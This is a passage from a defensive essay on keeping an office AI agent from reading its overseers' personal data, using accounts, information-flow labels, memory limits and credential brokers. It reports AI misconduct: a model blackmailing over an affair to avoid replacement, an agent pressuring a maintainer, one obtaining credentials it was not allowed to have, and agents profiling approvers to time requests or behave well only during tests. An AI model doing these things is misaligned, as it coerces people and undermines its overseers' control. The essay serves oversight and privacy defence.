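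These tests covered personal data of all kinds. Removing overseers' data should usually interfere less with an agent's work, because paying a supplier rarely depends on an approver's health. But if the operations agent sees only free/busy times, it can't tell a hospital appointment from a lunch that the analyst would happily move, so it will sometimes have to ask.

Restricting what the agent reads might also hide misconduct. If the head of operations' hotel bill goes to another inbox, the agent won't notice that the company paid for a private trip. The objection is fair, because an agent that reads everything could be a very good auditor.

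But the agent would be auditing the people who control it. Even an accurate report about the head of operations could lead the company to remove the person who was about to replace the agent, and the company would find it hard to tell whether the agent had reported the bill to avoid being replaced. Finance already checks expense claims. If the company wants an AI model to check them too, it can use a separate agent that the head of operations doesn't oversee.

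The operations agent can also keep access to the information most likely to reveal misconduct in its own area. If an approver repeatedly approves payments to a friend's company, the evidence is in the invoices and approvals that the agent already handles. Some fraud shows up only in personal data, for example when a supplier's bank account belongs to an approver. The finance system can compare the account numbers and alert finance staff to a match without showing the agent anyone's bank details.

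Specific checks will still miss misconduct that nobody thought to check for, which an agent with broader access might have caught. None of these benchmarks measures how often that would happen. For an office agent, I think missing such misconduct is a smaller risk than letting the agent collect secrets about its overseers, but a company with a serious fraud problem might reasonably disagree.

### When the user is the only overseer

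Personal assistants are the hardest case. Suppose one of the approvers has an AI assistant at home that reads their mail, pays their bills and books their appointments. The approver is its only overseer, and almost everything it reads is about them. The assistant has to know about a hospital appointment to book it, so withholding all of its overseer's data would make it useless.

The approver can still limit how much the assistant sees at a time. It can have access to bills while it pays them and to the calendar while it books something, instead of permanent access to ten years of mail. The most private correspondence can go to an account the assistant isn't connected to.

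Withholding information about the assistant's own future also helps. In the blackmail test, the model needed information about both the affair and its own replacement. A user considering cancelling an assistant can use another account to research alternatives and write to the provider. This doesn't address persuasion or impersonation, and the user has to remember to do it, but it takes almost no effort.

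Assistants may also collect a lot that they don't need. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* includes a prototype writing assistant that helps someone polish an email asking for a raise. The user deletes a sentence about treatment costs and pauses for 42 seconds on the line about salary. By default, the assistant keeps the draft, the editing record and its inferences from both. With the privacy settings on, it keeps none of this, and the user gets the same polished email. But people often can't tell what their own assistant does. In the same paper's audit of 30 AI products, only 40% of the privacy settings and actions had a documented default state.

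Many people may want to give assistants more access. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 people in the US nine ideas for AI agents that would manage their privacy. The three most popular would all act, with partial or full autonomy, on data that people had already shared. Such an agent could reduce what is public about an overseer, but it would have to go through the overseer's old posts and accounts. The participants judged storyboards, so we don't know how many would grant that access in practice.

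### From 22 open cells to 16

In the example company, scheduling requires only the times when people are free. The administrator turns off the agent's access to calendars and gives it a lookup tool that returns free/busy times. This closes five cells. Leave requests arrive as tickets, which the agent can forward to HR without opening anyone's record, so the company also removes the HR connector. That closes the administrator's HR cell and leaves 16 open:

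| Overseer | Mail | Calendar | Chat | HR record | Credentials | Public profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Open | Free/busy only | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Administrator | Open | Free/busy only | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Log analyst | Open | Free/busy only | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| First approver | Open | Free/busy only | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Second approver | Open | Free/busy only | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |

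Counting the calendar cells as closed is slightly generous, because busy times still reveal patterns. The agent can also read the reasons people give in their leave tickets until the company replaces those tickets with a form that sends the reason straight to HR.

The company also writes a policy that the agent may read only the operations inbox and the chat channels it works in. The agent can still open the rest of the administrator's mail and chats, because it reaches the operations inbox through the administrator's account and the same connection gives access to all of them. Cheong and colleagues distinguish between the sources an agent is authorised to use and the sources it can reach, and the policy reduces only the authorised ones.

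The administrator's notes file is open for the same reason, although no task needs it and credentials top the ranking. A password in the file might also let the agent back into the HR system, which would undo some of the progress. Apart from the five public profiles, the cells that are still open will stay open as long as the agent uses the administrator's account.

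## Separating the agent's accounts, records and credentials from the overseers'

The example company has a policy limiting what the operations agent may read, but its mail server enforces only the administrator's permissions. Compartmentalization builds the limit into the agent's own permissions. If the agent's account can open only the operations inbox, the server blocks access to everything else, however the model interprets its instructions.

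Microsoft says that relying on prompts instead of hard limits on access is a common mistake in setting up agents. When the server refuses access, it also logs the attempt. If the agent tries to open the head of operations' mailbox at 3 a.m., the log analyst can see that and look into it.

### Whose account the agent uses

Anthropic explains that with delegated access, Claude inherits each user's permissions, so people cannot use it to read files that are closed to them. This does little to protect overseers' data, because the user may be an overseer.

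Delegated access also tends to put the person's name in the log. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. Suppose the log shows that the first approver's account approved a £9,000 payment at 16:10. If the agent works through that account, the approver may truthfully say they never saw the request, but no one can confirm this from the log. More detailed logs would help, and Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action and any person it acted for.

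Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives practical reasons why the company stopped having Claude act as the user in shared Slack channels. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Several people may also direct one agent together, and no single person's permissions would be right for all of them.

| | Delegated access | Service account |
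|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The person's, unless the product also records the agent | The agent's |
| What the agent can open | Whatever the person can, including access the person gains later | Whatever an administrator grants, plus anything people send it |
| Who can use its access | The person who connected it | Everyone who can give it instructions |
| How to cut it off | Disconnect it from each person's account | Revoke one identity |
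| What tends to go wrong | It reads an overseer's mail or acts in an overseer's name | It collects permissions, and colleagues reach data through it that they can't open themselves |

A service account can still have too much access. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if their channel has access. In the example company, connecting the HR system to a channel would let everyone in that channel ask about the log analyst's sick leave. Anthropic suggests that administrators limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. A channel for HR staff could meet that standard and still give the agent everyone's records, so the company also has to consider what the agent needs.

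Anthropic reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start and cut back later. In the same post, it also advises starting with a few channels and adding access one deliberate grant at a time. Expanding access gradually is safer for an agent that works alongside its overseers, because permission creep makes later cuts unlikely.

Service accounts are also more work. Somebody has to create the account, take responsibility for it, change its credentials and eventually close it. The agent can no longer read supplier emails sent to one person's mailbox, so colleagues have to forward them. For occasional tasks that need more access, Microsoft recommends keeping the account's permanent permissions minimal and adding temporary ones that expire when the task ends.

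No finished standard covers any of this yet. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out NIST's plan for a project on the subject and asked for comments. They asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to tie a human approval to a particular person. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, but their concern was whether users may see the result, not whether the agent should.

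NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November 10 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The demonstration project was still being planned at that point. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more. The project will start with agents inside companies, where the operator has more control.

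### Claude in Slack

Claude Tag, Claude's version for Slack, uses both arrangements. It uses the sender's own account in one-to-one direct messages and service accounts elsewhere, including in group messages, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity*.

Anthropic also divides access by channel. All the public channels in a workspace share one identity, while each private channel has its own. In the legal department's private channel, for example, Claude can't reach code that an administrator granted only to the engineers. Facts Claude remembers from public channels are available across the workspace, but facts from a private channel stay in that channel's own store.

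A direct message can give Claude access to an overseer's connected mailbox, including any thread about replacing the agent. The company can turn off direct messages for everyone, but then nobody can use them to get help with their own mail.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents", because it involved no personal credentials. There is now an exception. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes how Claude can use a person's own mail or calendar for a task that they request in a channel:

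1. Claude asks for permission in a prompt that only the requester can see.
2. The requester refuses, allows it, or allows it on condition that they review every result. They can save either kind of permission for future tasks, and Claude then starts those without asking.
3. Claude works with the requester's permissions, and the log records the work under the requester's name.
4. If the requester didn't ask to review everything, Claude checks the result for sensitive content, such as health information or HR records, and holds back anything the check flags.

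Other people in the channel can't use the requester's connectors, and Claude never uses them for work it starts itself. These are sensible protections against colleagues, but they do much less to protect an overseer from the agent, which has already read the mail by the time the check runs. Anthropic also calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee".

On the more expensive Enterprise plan, an administrator can require human review of every result, but no setting turns off personal connectors in channels for a whole organisation. To keep mail out, a company has to restrict the mail connector itself. If the example company used Claude Tag, it would have to restrict it for at least the five overseers and also turn off direct messages. Otherwise, any overseer could restore delegated access with a click.

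### Access that depends on what the agent has read

Fixed permissions can't express a rule such as "the agent may read either of these, but not both". In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published a model for such rules, designed for consultants who advise competing companies. Under it, a consultant may choose either of two rival banks, but after reading one bank's files can no longer open the other's.

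The model sorts items into datasets, such as one bank's files, and groups datasets that must not mix into conflict classes. Let *D*(*x*) be the dataset that item *x* belongs to and *C*(*x*) its conflict class. A reader may open *x* only if, for every item *y* they have already read,

*D*(*y*) = *D*(*x*) or *C*(*y*) ≠ *C*(*x*).

A companion rule restricts writing, so that a consultant can't carry information from one side to a colleague on the other.

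A company could apply this to overseers by putting their personal records and the records about the agent's future in one conflict class. In the blackmail test, the model read emails about both an affair and its own replacement. Under the Brewer–Nash rule, reading either email would have blocked access to the other, so the model could not have connected them. Supplier invoices would belong to a different class and stay available.

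The rule works only if each item belongs to one dataset, but office mail often mixes personal and work matters. An approver might write, "I'm having surgery on Thursday, so let's choose the new agent before then." A single search can also return both a personal message and one about the replacement, and both then enter the model's context. To prevent that, software would have to sort the results before the agent received them.

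It is also unclear whether an agent counts as the same reader from one session to the next. A consultant has one memory, but an agent may start each session with an empty context and a file of notes from earlier ones. If the company clears the reading history after each session but keeps the notes, the agent can learn about the surgery on Monday and about its own replacement on Tuesday. If the company never clears the history, the agent permanently loses access to the other dataset once it reads a single personal message. A permanent ban on reading about its replacement would be simpler, since the agent doesn't need that information.

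The rule is more useful when an agent needs both kinds of information at different times. Suppose the operations agent has to forward an approver's leave ticket in the morning and ask the same person to approve a payment in the afternoon. The company could treat sending the approval request as a second kind of access, and have the system pass the request to a new session that hasn't seen the ticket or any notes about it. However, the rule always allows the first read, so a session that reads only an approver's private mail complies with it and could use what it learns to imitate that approver.

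### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and checks the label before the data moves. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule, as *SPA* (2026) summarises it, sensitive data should not flow to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. Biba's matching rule for trustworthiness keeps untrusted data from influencing important actions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this for agents. One of its labels lists the people who may read an item. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. If an HR note is open to an HR officer and the log analyst, and a ticket is open to the log analyst and both approvers, then only the log analyst may read a summary of the two. FIDES would let the agent send that summary to the log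 analyst but not post it in the operations channel. Ordinary software makes this check before each tool call, so the model can't change the result by arguing.

The labels are hard to maintain with language models because any part of the text in a model's context might influence any sentence it writes. FIDES therefore has to give each response the combined label of everything in the context. If the operations agent reads one sick note and then answers 40 suppliers in the same session, all 40 replies carry the sick note's label and the system blocks them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context's label can quickly become too restrictive in this way.

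FIDES avoids this by storing restricted data outside the model's context and giving the model only a name for it, such as "read_emails_0". The model can use the name to forward the emails without reading them. If the task depends on the emails' contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a format that the first model specifies. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so the company might safely release it even if it would withhold a free-text summary.

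This would let the operations agent forward a leave ticket to HR without reading it. But Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to defend against outsiders who tamper with what the agent reads, and they treat the model itself as trusted. FIDES includes a tool that lets the model open hidden data. To protect overseers, a company would have to disable that tool for their records and block those records from entering the agent's context.

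The agent can also learn a lot by combining small answers, as it can with the free/busy tool. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so the company should limit how often the agent can ask and whom it can ask about.

Labels also don't cover what an agent can infer from the events it observes. Suppose the system hides the reason for an absence but sends medical cases to an occupational health mailbox. An agent that sees a ticket go there can infer that the absence is medical. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't stop indirect flows like this. Once the agent had used restricted data, stopping them would mean blocking almost every action that others could observe, and they consider that too restrictive.

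On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a simpler agent under the same rules. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent misuses what it learns about its overseers, so these results mainly show that strict labels need not make an agent useless.

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that the labels also disappear at the end of each run, so facts saved to the agent's memory lose their labels. MemLineage signs each memory record together with its trust label, so any later change to the label can be detected.

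A simpler approach would be to describe the labels in the prompt and ask the model to respect them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence of this kind, a strict written procedure for checking identity and consent before sharing anything. The paper's new attacks looked like ordinary work, so the model often failed to recognise that the procedure applied, and it leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items. When software outside the model enforced the rules, leakage was between 0% and 3.3% across their tests, and usefulness on ordinary tasks was 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues labelled each record according to who owned it, without relying on the agent to judge what looked sensitive. A company could do the same with overseers' mailboxes and HR files.

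### Rules learned from the agent's behaviour

Writing access rules by hand is tedious, and nobody can list every legitimate input in advance. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that derives the rules instead. The software records the agent's tool calls while people use it normally during a trial period, then groups similar calls and turns them into limits on inputs, operating hours and the order of actions. One research agent could read text files only between 07:33 and 20:25, and only after listing the folder's contents.

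The test covered two applications, with rules learned from 60 ordinary runs of each. The rules caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate runs. With only 20 violations, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 32%. Rules learned from only 10 runs accepted practically any input.

For overseer data, the main weakness is the assumption that nothing improper happens during the trial. If the operations agent uses the administrator's account throughout those weeks and regularly opens the approvers' mail, the software will learn to treat this as normal. The company should therefore separate the accounts first, then use learned rules to catch unusual behaviour within the new limits.

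Someone should also read the rules that control the agent's file access. Abaev and colleagues describe the research agent's access as limited to two folders, but the pattern they print also accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces. A reviewer who knew the notation would notice this quickly, but it would be much harder to spot from the agent's behaviour, because the agent might not try to open a file in another folder for months.

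### Leaks between cooperating agents

Separate accounts help less if the agents that use them talk to each other. Suppose the company adds an HR agent that can read leave records. The operations agent asks it whether the log analyst can cover a shift on Tuesday. The HR agent replies that the analyst has a hospital appointment, and the operations agent now has information that it cannot access through its own account.

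Security specialists call it a confused deputy problem when a program with more access does something on behalf of one with less. In December 2025, OWASP, an open community of security specialists, published a list of the ten main risks of AI agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. The list includes insecure communication between agents, according to Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* places confused deputies under a different entry, on the abuse of identities and privileges, which also covers agents that delegate to one another without limiting what they pass on.

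A company can restrict the HR agent's replies to a fixed form, such as "Available: no", which answers the question about the shift without giving a reason. The HR system should check the permissions of both the agent that first made the request and the agent that delivers it. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which carries the original authority along a chain of people and agents so that it can be reduced at each step but not expanded.

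Agents can also pass on information without exchanging messages, through a shared folder, ticket queue or memory. In Claude Tag, a remark in one public channel about the analyst's treatment could enter the memory shared across the workspace and appear in another channel. A company that uses the Brewer–Nash rule would need to keep one reading history for all agents that can reach each other. Otherwise, one agent could read about the affair and another about the replacement.

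### Where to discuss the agent

Overseers need somewhere the agent can't read to discuss replacing, retraining or restricting it. The most obvious reason is the behavior seen in the blackmail test. An agent that reads these discussions can also learn who is pressing for a change and who is undecided, and so whom to try to influence. If the discussions include plans for a test, the agent can behave well until the test is over.

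Even if the company hides its replacement plans from an agent, the agent may still have other reasons to pressure overseers. In July, Claude Mythos 5 pressured a maintainer just to complete its task, with no threat of replacement. Another agent might do the same to get a payment approved, so the company also needs to protect overseers' personal information.

In Claude Tag, the overseers need a private channel without the agent, because Claude can search public channels by keyword even if nobody has added it to them. Only the owner should be able to add apps to the private channel. The overseers should also use a separate mailbox. If an overseer discusses the agent's replacement in their usual mailbox and later connects that mailbox to an assistant, the assistant can read the whole discussion.

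Mail from outside can also reveal to the agent that the company is trying out a competing product, because the supplier's invoice will normally go to the operations inbox, where the agent will process it. Quotes, trial invoices and renewal notices for the agent should therefore go to the oversight mailbox. Meeting titles could reveal a trial too, but the free/busy tool already hides them.

Some people may reasonably object to hiding plans from an agent whose cooperation they want. An agent that doesn't know about a plan can't make a sensible case against it, and Claude Opus 4 preferred to plead with decision-makers when it had that option. The owner can still ask the agent about its work, or have it prepare a handover, without showing it the discussion of the plan. A short notice with no names, sent after the decision, would give the agent the information it needs.

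Separation is harder for AI companies because they use models to help oversee other models. The Mythos Preview instance that reviewed Anthropic's draft assessment had to read staff discussions to do its job. A company can limit the exposure by giving each reviewing model a temporary account that can open only the relevant threads and can't send messages or keep notes. The model still reads the discussions but has little opportunity to use them later.

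### Keeping credentials out of reach

Separate accounts don't protect overseers' information if the agent can obtain credentials it was never meant to have, as earlier versions of Mythos Preview did at Anthropic.

A credential broker holds the agent's credentials so that the agent never has them. In Claude Tag, for example, the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated working environment, and sends its request without a credential. Agent Proxy checks the request against the administrator's rules. If they allow it, the proxy takes the credential from a separate store, attaches it and sends the request on. Administrators can also limit a credential to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests.

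Because the broker holds the key, the agent can't copy it into a file, a message or its memory. But the agent can still do anything the key permits, so a broker doesn't protect the HR mailbox if it holds a key to it. For the same reason, Anthropic tells administrators to always connect a dedicated account, never a personal login.

Agent Proxy doesn't cover everything either. Anthropic notes that the proxy's rules don't apply to Claude's web searches, which run on Anthropic's servers. Even if an administrator blocked every outside website, an agent could still search for the log analyst's name and read the results.

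If a credential leaks, a short lifetime limits the damage. NIST explains that many tokens work for whoever holds them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A copied token can work until it expires, so a 15-minute token can be misused for far less time than a 90-day one. The short lifetime only helps if the agent can't renew the token itself, so the broker should do that. NIST also recommends tokens bound to their sender, which require proof with each request that the sender holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

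An overseer's approval needs stronger protection than a password or a button in a chat window. An agent with delegated access to the approver's account might be able to press the button itself. NIST also points out that agents can ask people for more information during a task, and that this feature could be used to collect credentials. An approver used to answering the agent's questions might well type in a password.

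A hardware security key is a small device that stores a private key and doesn't export it. To approve a payment, the approver opens the request on an approval page, which sends the device a new code tied to that payment. When the approver touches the device, it signs the code, and the payment system checks the signature. An agent that has the approver's password and mailbox and can imitate their writing still can't produce the signature.

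Most of these devices have no screen, so the approver has to trust the computer's screen. If the agent controls that computer, the agent could show the approver a £500 payment while submitting one for £50,000. Approvers should therefore review requests on a device that the agent can't operate.

They should also reserve the key for important actions. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, as they do when attackers flood them with login prompts. The key also can't show whether somebody was threatening the approver when they touched it, so high-stakes actions may also need approval from two people.

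### From 16 open cells to 5

The example company creates a service account for the operations agent. The account has access to the operations inbox, one work channel and the free/busy lookup tool. The administrator then disconnects their own account and revokes its tokens, because the agent could otherwise keep using that account. The overseers get their own private mailbox and channel.

| Kind of data | Open before | What the company changes | Open after |
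|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 5 | The agent can open only the operations inbox; expense claims and mail about the agent go elsewhere | 0 |
| Chat | 5 | The agent can read only its work channel; overseers discuss it in the private one | 0 |
| Credentials | 1 | The administrator's notes file is out of reach, and its passwords move to a password manager | 0 |
| Public profile | 5 | Nothing | 5 |

The calendar and HR cells were already closed. The administrator should also change every password listed in the notes file, because the agent has had weeks to read it.

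Separating mail and chat accounts protects overseers' personal information only if overseers keep it out of the inbox and channel that the agent still reads. An approver who answers a request by email may mention a bad back. The approval page prevents this by offering only buttons and a fixed list of reasons. The company can run supplier mail through the filter that extracts invoice fields.

All five remaining cells are public profiles. That count assumes a product that can confine the agent to its own channel. If the company used Claude Tag with its default settings, the agent could still search anything the overseers posted in public channels, and the chat cells would stay open until the overseers moved those conversations.

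## Limiting what builds up in memory, logs and public sources

The operations agent can now read only the operations inbox, one work channel and a tool that shows when people are free. But it deals with the same five overseers every day, so it can accumulate small facts about them. If it asks for 20 approvals a week, it will see about 1,000 decisions in a year, each with a time and a reason. From these, it could work out when the approvers start work, which suppliers make them hesitate and when they stop reading carefully. The log analyst's comments on the agent's mistakes show what the analyst checks, and the team leads' messages in the work channel show how they write. A review of permissions would find nothing wrong, because the agent is allowed to see all of this.

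### How a profile forms

Language models are good at inferring personal traits from ordinary text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, AutoProfiler, whose developers reported 85% to 92% accuracy in extracting sensitive traits from pseudonymous posts.

Harmless notes can also combine into a sensitive one, as the clues about dialysis did. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 fictional cases in which several conversations together reveal something that no single one does. In one case, the user mentions the date of an appointment, then a booking code. A public directory later shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list for the appointment. Across six memory systems,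 a small model stated the whole sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although the task never required it. These figures count only what the model wrote, so they don't measure how often it could have made the connection.

An agent's memory can also lead people to reveal more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 traits from a US census record, such as age, income and disability. Each user talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. By the later sessions, the records of assistants that consulted their memory revealed more traits than those of assistants that didn't. The assistants with memory mentioned or assumed things from earlier sessions, and the users confirmed them or didn't dispute them.

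The same thing could easily happen at work. The agent tells a team lead that it has held a question until after the school run, and the team lead replies that the school run takes until half past nine this week. The agent now has a more precise note about the team lead's children, even though nobody asked about them.

Refusing to answer didn't reliably help the simulated users. When they declined to discuss a trait, the assistant's next guess tended toward the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance. Language models played the users, so the rates may differ for real people, though a pilot with eight people had similar results.

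### Retention and memory cleaning

Overseers can't stop personal information from building up in an agent's memory just by being careful about what they ask it to remember. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's logs and memory, warns that automated memory can turn a passing question into a permanent part of someone's profile.

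The simplest limit is an expiry date. If the operations agent's notes about approvals expire after 30 days, it has notes on about 86 decisions at any time instead of 1,000. It can still remember last week's supplier dispute, but it will have trouble seeing how an approver behaves at the end of each quarter.

Deletion has to cover every place where the agent may have put the information. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn from experience by updating their memories, prompts, skills or model parameters, and notes that a private fact can move from one of these to another. For example, the operations agent might record in a note that approvers ask fewer questions before ten o'clock, then save a procedure that sends large invoices at nine. The procedure would remain after the note expired. The company should therefore either give saved procedures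 the same expiry date as the notes or have a person read them. It should also make sure that the supplier doesn't train models on the company's data.

Dassanayake and colleagues propose a more selective method, which they call memory sanitisation. A separate, weaker model reads the agent's memory and removes anything that could identify or compromise an employee. They call this model "trusted" because they assume it is too weak to scheme or collude with the agent. The trusted model can clean the memory during or between conversations.

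Cleaning the memory more often gives the agent less time to build a profile. But the cleaner will sometimes delete information that the agent needs, so Dassanayake and colleagues expect frequent cleaning to make the agent's work worse. Frequent cleaning may also take a lot of computation if the memory is large. They leave open how often to clean, and they did not test the method.

Mistakes could accumulate quickly. If each cleaning wrongly deleted 1% of the useful notes, 59% of the original ones would remain after a year of weekly cleaning, and only 8% after cleaning on each of 250 working days. This rough calculation assumes that the cleaner makes fresh mistakes every time, whereas a real one would probably judge the same note the same way twice. The company could reduce the losses by cleaning each note only once, when the agent writes it. But the cleaner would then miss facts that can be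 inferred only by combining several notes, like the counselling appointment, so it would also need to check each person's notes together from time to time.

Yang and colleagues tested several related methods. The table shows their results for A-Mem, a memory system that stores linked notes.

| Method | Cases in which the agent stated the sensitive fact | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% |
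| Telling the agent to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% |
| Replacing shared names with a different label in each record | 5.6% | 19.2% |

Masking personal details worked, but the agent completed only about a quarter as many tasks. Changing the labels worked fairly well because the agent could no longer easily tell that two records concerned the same person. This caused only a small drop in completed tasks, but refusals roughly doubled, and answers became less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the records.

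Kaneko and colleagues also found that when they anonymised each session's summary before storing it, the assistant lost most of its improvement in keeping track of earlier conversations. When they instead told the assistant not to state, assume or ask about the user's traits unless the user raised them, it kept most of the benefits, and the records revealed only about as much as they did without memory. The instruction is worth giving to the operations agent because it may stop overseers from volunteering more, although it doesn't remove what the agent already knows.

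For an office agent, I think it is better to restrict what enters the memory than to clean it afterwards. The operations agent could have a record for each supplier and ticket, with fixed fields such as payment terms and open questions, and no place for notes about staff. The cleaner would only have to check the few fields that allow free text. The agent would no longer remember that one approver likes short summaries, but the company could tell it to keep every request under 100 words.

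### Recognising people from their writing

An overseer may be identifiable even when their name is hidden. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single unsigned text, without giving them web access or samples of anyone's writing. Most of the texts were anonymous reviews from the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, and their authorship had never been public.

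Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave agents web search and asked them to identify the people behind interview transcripts. The interviews were synthetic, but they used public facts about real people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, revisited the well-known privacy problem of identifying people in Netflix's anonymised film ratings. Lermen and colleagues tested whether agents could identify users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

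| Test | What the model had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | One anonymous review | Named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 reviews |
| Same test, smaller sample | One review and a list of 3,672 possible reviewers | Named the reviewer of 76% of 2,000 reviews |
| Lermen and colleagues | A summary of a user's posts without direct identifiers, and web search | Named 67% of 338 users; 90% of the names it gave were right |
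| Ko and colleagues | Very sparse film ratings | Identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method |
| Wen and Li | An interview transcript with names masked, and web search in most set-ups | At least one of 12 set-ups identified the person in 85.3% of 143 transcripts |

Most of these people were easier to identify than a typical team lead. The Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and Wen and Li's interviews drew on people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. At least one set-up had also already solved each of the 143 transcripts before the masking. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there. A model's training data probably poses little risk to an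 approver who rarely writes in public.

However, the operations agent doesn't need training data to recognise an approver, because it can compare new text with messages it has already seen. Lermen and colleagues tested a similar comparison by splitting Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, then matching each earlier part to the right later part among 10,000 candidates. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, their method matched about a third of users. The operations agent has an easier problem because it has only two approvers to choose from.

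### What this means for role labels and redaction

A role label protects an overseer less if it always refers to the same person. If one person is always "Approver A", the agent can build a profile of Approver A without knowing the name, and one signed email would then reveal whose profile it is. Giving each decision its own reference, such as "approval 4471", is safer. This applies Yang and colleagues' method of changing labels to make records harder to link.

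The duty rota can also reveal who is deciding. If the approver who refuses 20% of requests alternates weeks with the one who refuses 2%, the agent would see about four refusals out of 20 requests in one week and usually none in the next. It could soon learn to save awkward requests for the second week. If the approval system picks an approver at random for each request, the agent can't choose its approver by waiting. The system could also release answers once an hour, which would hide exactly when each approver works. With only two approvers, a random guess about who decided a request would still be right half the time, but the agent would learn less about either of them.

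Free-text comments are harder to disguise. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. For a set of private peer reviews, the share that two models could attribute to their authors fell from about 41% to 15%. The remaining clues were mostly in what the reviewers said. The company could have someone turn the log analyst's comments into general instructions before the agent sees them. For example, a complaint could become "Check the bank details whenever a supplier changes its address", which is just as useful to the agent and much less personal.

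Removing names from documents is not enough. In Wen and Li's test, automatic masking of names and similar details reduced agents' average accuracy at identifying people from 75.1% to 62.0%. Agents could still identify people from ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and dates. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find such phrases, using records of how earlier agents had identified people. Redacting the phrases it found changed only 2.6% of the characters and reduced accuracy to 35.1%. A company that gives its agent old project reports could therefore start by removing combinations of role, project and date.

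Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced accuracy further, to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the agent had already found it during its searches.

The software around a model may also reveal an overseer's identity. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quote the account holder's email address when it attributed a text the account holder had written. The company should check what account details its product adds to the prompt. Otherwise, its role labels may be pointless.

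### The open web

The five cells still open in the grid are the overseers' public profiles, the kind of material that the agent in the matplotlib case used against the maintainer. The company can restrict its own agent's browsing. The operations agent probably needs only suppliers' websites, delivery tracking and the companies register, so the administrator can allow those sites and turn off general web search. Blocking searches for overseers' names would be weaker, because the agent could search for "head of operations" and the company's name instead. If the agent occasionally needs to search more widely, a separate session without access to the agent's memory or mail could do the search and return only the answer.

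Turning off search doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In Wen and Li's test, three models without search identified 15% to 28% of the original interview subjects. For two of the strongest models, Wen and Li estimate that blocking only what the models could retrieve would prevent about half of the successful identifications. These subjects again had a public presence, so turning off search should protect a more private overseer better.

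The company can also publish less about its overseers. Its website doesn't need to say who approves the agent's payments, and contracts with suppliers can give a role address instead of a person's. Overseers who want to reduce their own exposure could take these steps:

1. Search for their name, old usernames and phone number, and note anything that reveals a home address, a relative or an account they thought was anonymous.
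2. Deal first with anything that someone could use to threaten them, then with details that would make a false message convincing.
3. Make old accounts private or delete them, and ask websites and people-search services to remove what remains. In the EU and the UK, the law sometimes gives people a right to have such data erased.
4. Search again after a few months, because copies can survive and people-search services may list someone again.

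Deleting a post can stop an agent from finding it, if no copy remains, and may keep it out of later training data. But as Desai and colleagues point out, deletion does not remove the post from models that have already learned from it. Lermen and colleagues warn that each specific detail someone posts makes it easier to link their accounts, so it also helps to stop posting such details.

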